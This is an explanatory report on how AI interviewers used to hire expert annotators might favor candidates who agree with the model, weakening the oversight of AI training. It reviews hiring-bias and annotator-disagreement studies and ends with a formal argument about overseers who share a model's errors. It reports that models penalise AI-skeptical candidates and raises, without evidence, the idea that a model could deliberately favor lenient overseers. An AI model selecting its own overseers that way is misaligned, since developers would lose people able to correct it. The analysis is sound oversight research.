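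The choice of writing tool could still change who was shortlisted. In the worst combination, all the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates for each job then lost their places because of the difference in tools. When everyone used the same model, the letters and ordinary variation in the scores displaced about two in 25.

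Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preference to features they could measure. Evaluators strongly favored letters that resembled the job advertisement, and also favored letters that were easy to read. After the researchers accounted for such features, knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing to the explanation. A candidate could therefore get much of the benefit by echoing the job advertisement, whether in writing or in speech.

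They also found that a model's fairness depends on which documents it is given. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when given only cover letters and the most neutral when also given the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the opposite pattern. So a vendor can't safely choose an AI interviewer from a published ranking based on cover letters.

### Candidates who are cautious about AI

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a candidate's opinion of AI affects how models judge the candidate. They took 566 résumés that did not mention AI and had GPT-4o write four versions of each introduction, keeping the qualifications the same. One version expressed confidence in AI and favored automation. A skeptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. A neutral version treated AI as an ordinary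 tool, and the fourth did not mention AI.

Seven models then compared the versions in pairs. The table shows the neutral version's wins minus its losses against the skeptical version, as a share of all comparisons. In the first column, both versions describe the same candidate. In the second, they describe two different candidates from the same occupation, and the researchers swap the attitudes between the candidates and average the results.

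| Model | Same candidate | Different candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 17% |

When candidates were otherwise identical, most models nearly always rejected the one who expressed caution about AI. When the candidates differed in other ways too, their qualifications usually decided the outcome. For vendors, this means an excellent cardiologist will probably pass whatever she thinks of AI, but a few words of caution could decide the outcome near the pass mark, where many candidates are almost equal.

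The models did not consistently favor enthusiasm. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version to the neutral one by 37 percent, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by 34 percent. The experiment also does not prove that models favor people who agree with them, because it varied the candidates' opinions without measuring the models' own. The models often described the less cautious versions as more efficient or strategic, so they may have treated oversight as irrelevant to most jobs.

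Expert annotators are hired to oversee models. A physician who believes that models make things up and need checking is well suited to grading a model's medical advice, and a laboratory should want to hire that person. A preference that slightly distorts the hiring of chefs would do more harm in the hiring of annotators.

Mao and colleagues tried to show such harm with simulated company boards, in which GPT-4o played every member and followed written instructions to be trusting or skeptical of AI. Trusting boards approved 86.5 percent of flawed proposals, compared with 14.9 percent for skeptical boards, while both approved 97.5 percent of sound ones. The result is better evidence of how GPT-4o follows instructions than of how carefully real people with these opinions check a proposal.

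The attempts to remove the bias are more useful to vendors, because they partly backfired. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore attitudes toward AI, its preference for the version that never mentioned AI over the skeptical one rose from 13 to 82 percent. They also tried scoring skills, impact and professionalism separately and recording the attitude in a field that did not count toward the score. This reduced the trusting version's advantage over the version that never mentioned AI from 81 to 14 percent, but the skeptical version's deficit against that version was 63 percent, still larger than the original 13 percent. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may have discarded evidence of skill at oversight along with the attitude.

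For opinions about facts and ethics, the evidence is indirect. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined Thai bar-exam essays that depended on a point the rules leave open. Three examiners gave one answer marks of 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The study describes the models as agreeing with the majority, and more capable models came no closer to the dissenting examiner. But the models' marks are also near the examiners' average of 5.3, so they could reflect compromise as much as agreement.

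The study also notes that a developer who picks the model judge that agrees best with a panel's average will pass over a model that shares the minority's reading. A vendor that tuned its interviewer this way would build in the majority view, and a lawyer with a defensible minority view could lose marks for it. The direct experiment would be to write equally good answers on both sides of one disputed medical question, record which side the model itself takes, and check whether it scores that side higher.

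### Race, gender and names

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants for entry-level American jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, passed candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender on 13 of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models favored women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two showed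 no clear difference.

Gao and colleagues think that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. Their results fit that explanation, but one old model is weak evidence for a trend. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender bias, so newer models do not necessarily favor minorities or women.

A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total, although its average gap was 3 points. Most of these differences cancelled out because some favored one group and some the other. They would barely affect an impact ratio, even though each would matter to the applicant.

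Other studies agree more about gender than about race. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and nearly all favored women, but other research suggests the opposite, possibly because the tasks were worded differently. Pagan and colleagues cite research using a different method, in which models retrieve matching résumés from a collection. White-sounding and female names did better, and Black men's names did worst. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of audit method can matter as much as the demographic bias itself.

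Vendors can hide names from the scoring model, which would remove this cue, but they can't hide how someone talks as easily. Group differences can also arise before any scoring. For example, women were less likely than men to complete the one-way interviews that Avery and colleagues studied.

### From résumés to spoken answers

Interview candidates usually answer in their own words, so the model is not comparing its own prose with a person's unless a candidate reads a chatbot's answers aloud. Transcripts of human speech all contain false starts and repetitions, and they differ from one another much less than a typical résumé differs from GPT-4o's version of it, so the biases of 67 to 82 percent should not carry over. Self-preference could still affect the written parts of an application, such as a résumé or the explanations in an annotation test.

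A model's preference for certain phrasing could carry over to screening, because the model still reads words. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested one such preference in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* using 100 common interview questions. For each question, they wrote a confident answer and a hedged version with the same content but added phrases such as "I think" or "it seems". Seven models gave the confident answers an average of 3.276 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.610, which is 20 percent lower. The abstract's figure of 25.6 percent appears to express the same gap as a share of the lower score.

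The models often gave a reason other than hedging for their marks. Across six models, the explanations cited missing detail for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the answers had the same content. A recruiter who read such an explanation might think the candidate had left something out.

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a possible source of bias against women. The research they cite found that women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of about half a hedge in a 300-word answer, so the effect on women is probably small. It could be larger for careful specialists. A hepatologist who says a dose is "probably safe" may be describing the evidence accurately, and a model that prefers "safe" would then reward the worse answer. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because its hedges were meant to express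 a manner of speaking rather than real uncertainty.

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded one-way video interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, transcribed them with software and removed identifying details. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. The Indian candidates' median scores for hireability, general impression and storytelling were between 2 and 2.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK and Ireland group. After the researchers controlled for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and hedging, the UK and Ireland group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability.

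The gap is a reason to test for bias against Indian speakers, but it does not prove bias, because the groups differed in other ways. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language and half were 30 or older. Older candidates have more work experience to describe, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. Transcription errors may also have lowered the Indian candidates' scores, though a manual check of 30 percent of the transcripts found that most errors involved names.

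To isolate the effect of names, the researchers inserted names suggesting different genders, castes and regions into 50 of the Indian transcripts. The names had no reliable effect on GPT-4o's scores. If there is a bias, it probably comes from how people speak, and removing names would not fix it.

Some newer models process sound directly, so accents can influence them without any transcription error. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested whether three such models gave equally helpful advice to speakers with different accents. LFM2-Audio's advice was most helpful to Southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern Europeans, a gap of 0.59 points. The gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. The models were giving advice, not scoring candidates, and in one of the comparisons no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

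Small effects can matter when few candidates pass. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a vendor accepts the top 5.6 percent of interviewees, as micro1 did. If one way of speaking raises scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, people who speak that way will pass 8.2 percent of the time, nearly one and a half times as often. If half of all candidates passed, the same advantage would raise their rate only from 50 to 58 percent.

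### Which questions a candidate gets

Résumé experiments can't test whether an AI interviewer's questions favor some candidates, because résumé screeners don't ask questions. The risk is greatest when the model writes new questions for each person, as micro1's does. Suppose two nephrologists give the same opening answer, but one sounds confident and the other hedges. The model asks the confident one about a difficult transplant case and asks the other to define a basic term. The first candidate gets a better chance to show her expertise, so even a scorer that graded both transcripts perfectly would rank her higher.

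Research on this route has focused on designing better interviews. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) describes a system that reads the conversation so far and selects the next question from a fixed list. The system is meant to measure skill without letting modesty or self-promotion distort the result. *HireWatch* (2026) uses 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful in the United States, to test whether models follow employment law, but a lawful question can still suit one candidate better than another.

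A vendor could test its own interviewer fairly cheaply by feeding it the same opening answers in confident and hedged versions, or in different dialects, and collecting the follow-up questions. Specialists who did not know which version had prompted each question would then rate the question's difficulty and how much knowledge a good answer could reveal.

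## Annotator studies: whether the choice of people changes the feedback

An AI interviewer's preferences can affect a finished model only if the experts it passes give different feedback from the experts it fails, and if training on that feedback changes the model. Researchers have tested both conditions with crowd workers grouped by gender, politics or ethnicity, and have measured how often experts disagree. Many of these raters were judging chatbot answers, as expert annotators do, so the findings apply better here than results from ordinary hiring. But the researchers did not choose their raters with AI interviews, and feedback from liberals and conservatives may differ more or less than feedback from cardiologists who score just above and just below a pass mark.

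### Raters from different groups

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence by testing finished models on American opinion-poll questions. Models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and well-off Americans than models without that training did. The annotators may have caused the shift, but the researchers could not compare versions of the same model trained on different people's feedback.

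*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, made such comparisons easier by linking every rating to a profile of the rater. It covers 1,500 crowd workers from 75 countries, who scored chatbots' replies from 0 to 100, often on contested subjects. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, reanalyzed the ratings of 1,394 of them, using a simple model of how a person scores an answer:

s = αr + β

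Here s is the rater's score and r is a reward model's score for the same answer. The rater's usual level is β, and α measures how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale. With one α and one β for everyone, the predictions had a typical error of 25.5 points. Estimating α and β separately for each rater, with some adjustment toward the average, reduced the error by 8.6 percent, to 23.3 points. Raters therefore have their own scoring habits, but most of the error has other causes.

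Demographics explained almost none of those habits. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only gender had a statistically clear effect, and it accounted for 1.8 percent of the variation in people's usual scoring level. The correction also could not improve the reward model's ability to pick the answer a person preferred, which stayed at 68.3 percent, because adding ten points to all of one physician's scores does not change which answer that physician scored highest. A harsh and a lenient physician who rank answers alike supply the same comparisons, so a laboratory would need to correct for harshness only if it trained on the scores themselves.

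Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested directly whether a trained model reflects the people who rated its training data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did (by 18 percent). Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did (by about 27 percent), and Black participants also rated them higher on this than White participants did (by 44 percent). These reported percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the rating itself. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44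 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained seven small open models on each group's ratings, using the same number from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. White participants' ratings produced scores 4.6 points higher than Black participants' ratings. Women's ratings produced answers 3.5 points less toxic than men's. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and matched human experts 85 percent of the time.

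The choice of people had a modest effect on the models. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between men's and women's ratings. Ali and colleagues also compared extremes, in which one group supplied all the feedback. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the feedback, an interviewer that raised the share of liberals from 50 to 60 percent would change emotional awareness by about half a point.

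Other results are mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two courses of action in short scenarios, with ten raters per scenario, and found similar tendencies across demographic groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. Annotators may not be the cause, because a reward model usually starts as a language model that already reflects opinions from its training text.

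Demographic groups are a rough way to describe raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues in which demographic details did not help a model predict individual raters' judgments. A vendor could therefore pass men and women at equal rates, and so have a perfect impact ratio, but still select people with unusual habits of judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues plotted how inconsistent each annotator was and found a continuous spread with no gap between good and bad annotators, so there is no distinct set of bad raters to remove.

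### How often experts disagree

Physicians have supplied the most data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Physicians considered the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so two verdicts picked at random from the full set would differ about 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Physicians judging the same case therefore agreed more often than chance, though not by a wide margin.

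The identity of the physician explained 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to random inconsistency. But part of it must come from the answers themselves, since they differ in whether they meet a criterion. How much can be estimated roughly from the disagreement rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two raters differ, or 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61 percent of the variation is between verdicts on the same case. Only 2.4 points of that come from some physicians being consistently stricter than others.

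A vendor vetting physicians can measure their strictness fairly easily, but removing the strictest and most lenient would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more on cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

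The rest of the disagreement could come from lasting differences in how physicians approach particular problems, or from physicians who would answer differently on another day. The choice of physician would matter only in the first case. No physician graded the same case twice, so these data cannot separate the two explanations. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same biopsies on two occasions and, for borderline cases, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

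Physicians disagreed most when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked information, splitting on 28.0 percent of those cases. They split on 13.4 percent of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2 percent for cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians who do not know the right treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. If a user asks about paracetamol without mentioning any illness, one physician might fail an answer for not asking about the liver, while another might accept it as suitable for most adults. Neither would have made a medical error, and clearer instructions from the laboratory could resolve the disagreement. However, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

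Differences between individual experts can be larger where a profession has competing ideas of good practice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one mental-health expert rated AI replies 4.19 out of 5 on average and another rated them 3.64. The experts applied different standards, such as how an AI should set boundaries with a user. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing. Because these panels were small, the results show that experts can differ systematically but not how common such differences are.

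Lawyers disagree a good deal too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams using a model solution. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts rated 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 but differed by about two points on average, so the experts agreed more on how the answers ranked than on what scores they deserved.

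German examination law usefully distinguishes examiners' errors from legitimate differences in judgment. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution wrong just because it departs from the model answer, but may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. By that standard, a lawyer who fails a chatbot's brief for adopting a respectable minority reading has made an error, but two lawyers may legitimately give the same brief 11 and 13 points.

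Experts still disagree when they spend more time on each comparison. For *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on real professional tasks, experts spent over an hour on each comparison of finished work from their own occupation. They agreed 71 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the physicians in *ClinAlign*.

### Experts and careful outsiders

Expertise does not always change the feedback. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models labelled the same texts. When the models gave a text the same label, experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time. Agreement was similarly high among attentive non-experts but much lower among crowd workers. When the models disagreed, agreement fell to 60 percent among experts and fell similarly among attentive non-experts.

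For easy texts like these, a vendor would gain more by testing whether people read carefully than by checking their degrees. Grading a treatment plan takes more specialized knowledge than labelling a text, and the physicians in *ClinAlign* often chose differently from ordinary users. A laboratory could also use disagreement among models to decide where to spend money, since the models disagreed on the same texts as the experts.

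### Answers that people can check

Raters have much less influence when a criterion refers to a fact. For *MKA* (2026), three professionals checked models' work against rubrics that specified computed values, tolerances and required fields. Any two of them agreed 99.8 percent of the time. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors judged legal answers using the official answer and the relevant documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88, and they did not need specialist legal knowledge. As long as an AI interviewer picks competent and careful people, which ones it picks could hardly affect this kind of feedback.

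*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes software that splits a legal answer into separate points for lawyers to grade. Splitting the answers raised the lawyers' agreement on correctness by 11 percent but left their agreement on relevance about as low as before.

Rubrics also move some of the experts' influence to an earlier stage, when someone decides what goes into them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 criteria on average. Two physicians may agree on whether an answer warns about alcohol, even if only one of them would have thought to make that a criterion. The choice of expert may therefore matter more for writing a rubric than for applying it.

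### Pooling, reviewing and weighting

Averaging several people's judgments removes much of the disagreement. In the 1968 law study that Nagl reviews, reliability rose from 0.58 for one professor to 0.96 for the average of all 17. Under the usual formula, the average of three professors would have a reliability of about 0.81.

The benefit depends on how far raters' errors are independent. If each person's errors have variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the error in an average of k people has variance

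σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If five raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their ratings removes 72 percent of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.3, it removes only 56 percent, and even thousands of raters could not remove more than 70 percent. An interviewer that selects people who think alike would raise this correlation, so the pooled feedback could get worse even if each annotator were slightly better.

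How a laboratory combines ratings can matter more than which group supplies them. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Use one rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

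Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by another 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between models trained on men's and women's ratings. The amount of training data explains part of the pattern, since raters were unanimous on only about 15 percent of answers. It does not explain why averaging beat a majority vote, because both leave at most one rating per answer. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves a minority's view that an answer is somewhat toxic.

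Averaging also has a drawback when experts follow different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* warns that the average of its mental-health experts' ratings may match none of their clinical approaches. If one therapist wants a chatbot to comfort a distressed user and another wants it to refer the user elsewhere, a laboratory has to choose between the two policies, and averaging the scores only hides that choice.

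A laboratory can also correct for raters' individual habits, as Raj did. His method multiplies each rater's apparent deviation from the average by a weight:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters truly differ, and V is the uncertainty in a given rater's estimate. Suppose a physician seems to score ten points above average and τ² is 100. If the physician has graded many answers and V is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the correction is eight points. If the physician has graded only a few and V is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the correction is 2.5 points. The method corrects for how people use a scale, but not for mistaken beliefs about which answer is better.

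Review can catch such mistakes if it is independent. Nagl describes how professional exams use practice scripts to get graders to apply the same standard, hidden scripts with known scores to catch graders who become stricter or more lenient, and a second grader to mark each answer separately. Graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen, so a vendor should not show its reviewers the first annotator's verdict.

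### Annotators who use language models

All these methods assume that the feedback comes from people. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known early estimate of how often it comes from AI instead. They asked workers on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts, looked for signs of AI in their keystrokes and prose, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample had only 44 workers, and summarizing is unusually easy to hand off to a language model.

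Newer estimates of AI use vary widely with the source of the workers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8 percent of the Prolific group and 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk group because they admitted using AI or their copying and pasting suggested it. Both sites had screened for people with approval rates above 98 percent. Two fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of these workers may have been the same few people.

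In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited through Prolific, however, ran 456 comments through a detector, which classified them all as human. Such detectors may miss people who use AI more carefully. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance when an AI agent imitates a whole respondent.

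The evidence on people who train AI comes from journalism. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models, two of them hired through Mercor. One said that people used AI and lost their jobs for it "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared a termination letter. Reviewers were instructed not to rely on AI detectors and to look for an overall pattern instead of a single clue. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI in this way. These accounts don't establish how common the practice is, and the contractors whom reviewers catch may be the less careful ones.

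An AI interview might worsen the problem of annotators handing their work to a model. If the interviewer favors polished, model-like answers, candidates who secretly use a chatbot will pass more often, and they may be more willing to use one at work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates use a chatbot and 12 percent of them pass, while 5 percent of the other 900 pass. The vendor hires 12 chatbot users and 45 others, so the share of chatbot users rises from 10 percent of candidates to 21 percent of hires. This is a hypothesis that researchers do not appear to have tested.

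Xu and Malkin's results give it some indirect support. Human raters judged the flagged participants' answers to be more polished and detailed, which an interviewer might reward. But only 67 percent of the flagged participants passed a simple reading question that any current chatbot could have answered, compared with 91 percent of the others. They had apparently used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

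A vendor could also use that carelessness to screen them out. A proctored annotation test like micro1's would be harder to pass by sounding fluent, as long as the proctoring stopped candidates from giving the test to a chatbot. Specialists may also have more to lose than survey takers if a vendor catches them. But even a good screen cannot prevent all AI use, because some annotators turn to AI only after they start work, as the retail expert at Mercor did.

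## When a model helps choose its own overseers: the formal argument

Annotators who never touch a chatbot can still bring a model's errors into training feedback, because an honest expert may simply agree with the model. If an AI interviewer gives such people higher scores, a vendor will hire more of them. This worry about circularity rests on four premises:

1. An AI interviewer's score depends partly on how far a candidate's judgment agrees with the interviewing model's.
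2. Vendors hire people with high scores, so the people they hire agree with the interviewing model more than the average applicant does.
3. The model that these people help train shares some of the interviewing model's errors.
4. People rarely correct errors that they share.

Their feedback therefore corrects fewer of the trained model's errors than feedback from equally competent people whom the vendor chose without regard to agreement. This comparison assumes equal competence, so an AI interviewer that was unusually good at recognizing competence could still improve the feedback overall.

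Agreement here means agreement on points where the model is wrong or the profession is divided. If a hepatologist agrees with a model that liver damage calls for less paracetamol, that does not count, because both are right. The evidence that agreement in this narrower sense raises scores is indirect. Models favor their own prose, and most of them mark down a candidate who is cautious about AI when two candidates are otherwise equal. These effects do not require intent. A model could in principle also favor lenient overseers deliberately, but the studies of self-preference and correlated errors discussed here do not test for that.

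### How far selection shifts a panel

Plant and animal breeders face a similar calculation when they keep only the best individuals and want to know how much a related trait will change. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, a set of lecture notes on genetics, multiplies the intensity of selection by the accuracy of the measure and the spread of the trait. For a trait measured in standard deviations, the average shift among the people selected is

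shift = rλ, where λ = φ(z)/p

Here r is the correlation between the score and the trait, p is the share of candidates accepted, z is the pass mark in standard deviations above the mean score, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose an interview score has a correlation of 0.5 with competence and 0.2 with agreement, and that the two traits are unrelated and follow bell curves. The shifts are then:

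| Share accepted | λ | Rise in competence | Rise in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 5.6% (micro1's share of interviewees) | 2.02 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.53 |

At 1 percent acceptance, the average person hired is at about the 91st percentile of applicants for competence and the 70th for agreement. A stricter vendor gets more competence and more agreement, always in the ratio of 5 to 2, so it cannot reduce the lean toward agreement by raising its pass mark.

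Screening shifts the panel toward the model but barely makes it more uniform. The standard deviation of agreement with the model is 0.98 among those hired, compared with 1 among applicants. About 70 percent of those hired lean toward the model, up from 50 percent of applicants, and the other 30 percent lean away from it. A laboratory would still have many dissenters' reasons to read, but it would lose much of what the dissenters know if it relied on majority votes.

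Both correlations are invented for illustration, and 0.5 is high for competence, since good structured interviews average about 0.42 in ordinary hiring. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If the scores are bunched together, as language models' ratings often are, both shifts would be smaller.

### Whether the lean grows from one model to the next

A shift of half a standard deviation would be much more alarming if it grew every time a new model took over the interviews. Let d be the distance between the interviewing model's opinion and the average applicant's, in standard deviations of applicants' opinions. Suppose the interviewer deducts marks according to the square of the distance between a candidate's opinion, x, and the model's:

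−(x − d)² = −x² + 2dx − d²

The last term is the same for every candidate. The middle term raises the scores of people on the model's side of the average, in proportion to d, so the correlation between score and opinion is roughly cd for some constant c. The first term lowers the scores of people with strong opinions in either direction, so even an interviewer with exactly average opinions could narrow the range of views on a panel.

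Selection puts the average panel member at a distance of cλd from the average applicant. If the next model starts from the average applicant's opinion and training moves it a fraction k of the way toward the panel, its distance is

d′ = kcλd

The lean grows only if kcλ exceeds 1. With k = 0.5, c = 0.2 and 1 percent acceptance, kcλ is about 0.27. A lean of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.27 standard deviations in the next model, then to 0.07 and 0.02 in the two after that.

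Growth would require extreme conditions. With the same k and acceptance rate, c would have to exceed 0.75. At that level, the scores given by a model one standard deviation from the average would correlate more strongly with applicants' opinions than any known interview's scores correlate with ability. Stricter selection alone wouldn't be enough, because λ would have to exceed 10, and accepting one applicant in a million gives a λ of only about 5. Any growth would eventually stop because a correlation cannot exceed 1, which limits the next model to kλ standard deviations from the average applicant, or 1.33 at 1 percent acceptance.

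The starting point of each new model matters more. A laboratory might instead continue training the previous model. Or it might train a new one on much the same text as before, which gives it the same lean each time before any human feedback arrives. Starting from a lean of 1, the three versions go as follows:

| Each new model starts from | Next model | Second | Third | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
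| the average applicant's opinion | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| the previous model's opinion | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0 |
| a lean of 1 from its training text | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The lean doesn't grow without bound in any of these versions. But in the last one, which is probably closest to how laboratories build a new generation of models, it never disappears. An unselected panel would have halved the lean to 0.5, while the selected panel leaves it at 0.68. Screening therefore removes about a third of the feedback's corrective effect, even though kcλ is far below 1.

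In one of Walsh's exercises, a breeder who keeps the top 5 percent of each generation shifts a trait by half a standard deviation per generation, or five standard deviations in ten generations. Breeding produces this steady growth because each generation descends from the selected parents, whereas a vendor's applicants come from the same professions each time, whatever the last panel thought. Walsh also points out that strong selection achieves little if the trait is only weakly inherited, and k corresponds to inheritance here. Models trained on different groups' ratings have differed by only a few percentage points, which suggests that k may be well below 0.5.

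Applicants could also change. Xu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench the style favored by dominant models among applicants. If specialists learned to answer the way the interviewing model does, d would shrink because the profession had moved toward the model, and this would count as an improvement under the formula.

A more general model of feedback loops also finds that bias can stay within limits. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train partly on labels from their own predecessors. If each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, and each round brings m new labels from people and n from the latest model, the total bias never exceeds

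δ(m + n)/m

If a fifth of an annotation project's labels secretly came from a chatbot, the limit would be 1.25δ. If nine tenths did, it would be 10δ. The limit is not reassuring when δ is large, and in the paper's experiments gender bias in image labelling and toxicity in generated text both grew substantially. The result also assumes that the people supplying new labels are like those who supplied the first ones. An AI interviewer weakens that assumption because it changes the mix of people who supply labels.

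### Overseers who miss what the model misses

A model's blind spot can cause harm in a single round. Suppose a model recommends an outdated dose for patients with kidney disease, and 30 percent of the nephrologists who apply to a vendor make the same mistake. If the mistake counts toward the agreement that the interviewer rewards, and the vendor accepts 1 percent of applicants, about half of the nephrologists it hires will make the mistake. When three of them vote on an answer that contains the outdated dose, the chance that a majority approves it is 50 percent, compared with 22 percent for three randomly chosen applicants. The panel's greater competence doesn't lower this chance, because the example treats competence and agreement as unrelated.

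This matters even if the problem doesn't grow. Nephrologists who share the model's mistake mark the answer as good, or write the wrong dose into a rubric, and the next model makes the same mistake.

Experiments with models as both student and supervisor support the idea that a student learns less from a supervisor who makes the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1 percent, surpassing that of their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where the two models' initial errors differed more (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Part of that correlation reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was than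 its student at the outset, and it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for this difference.

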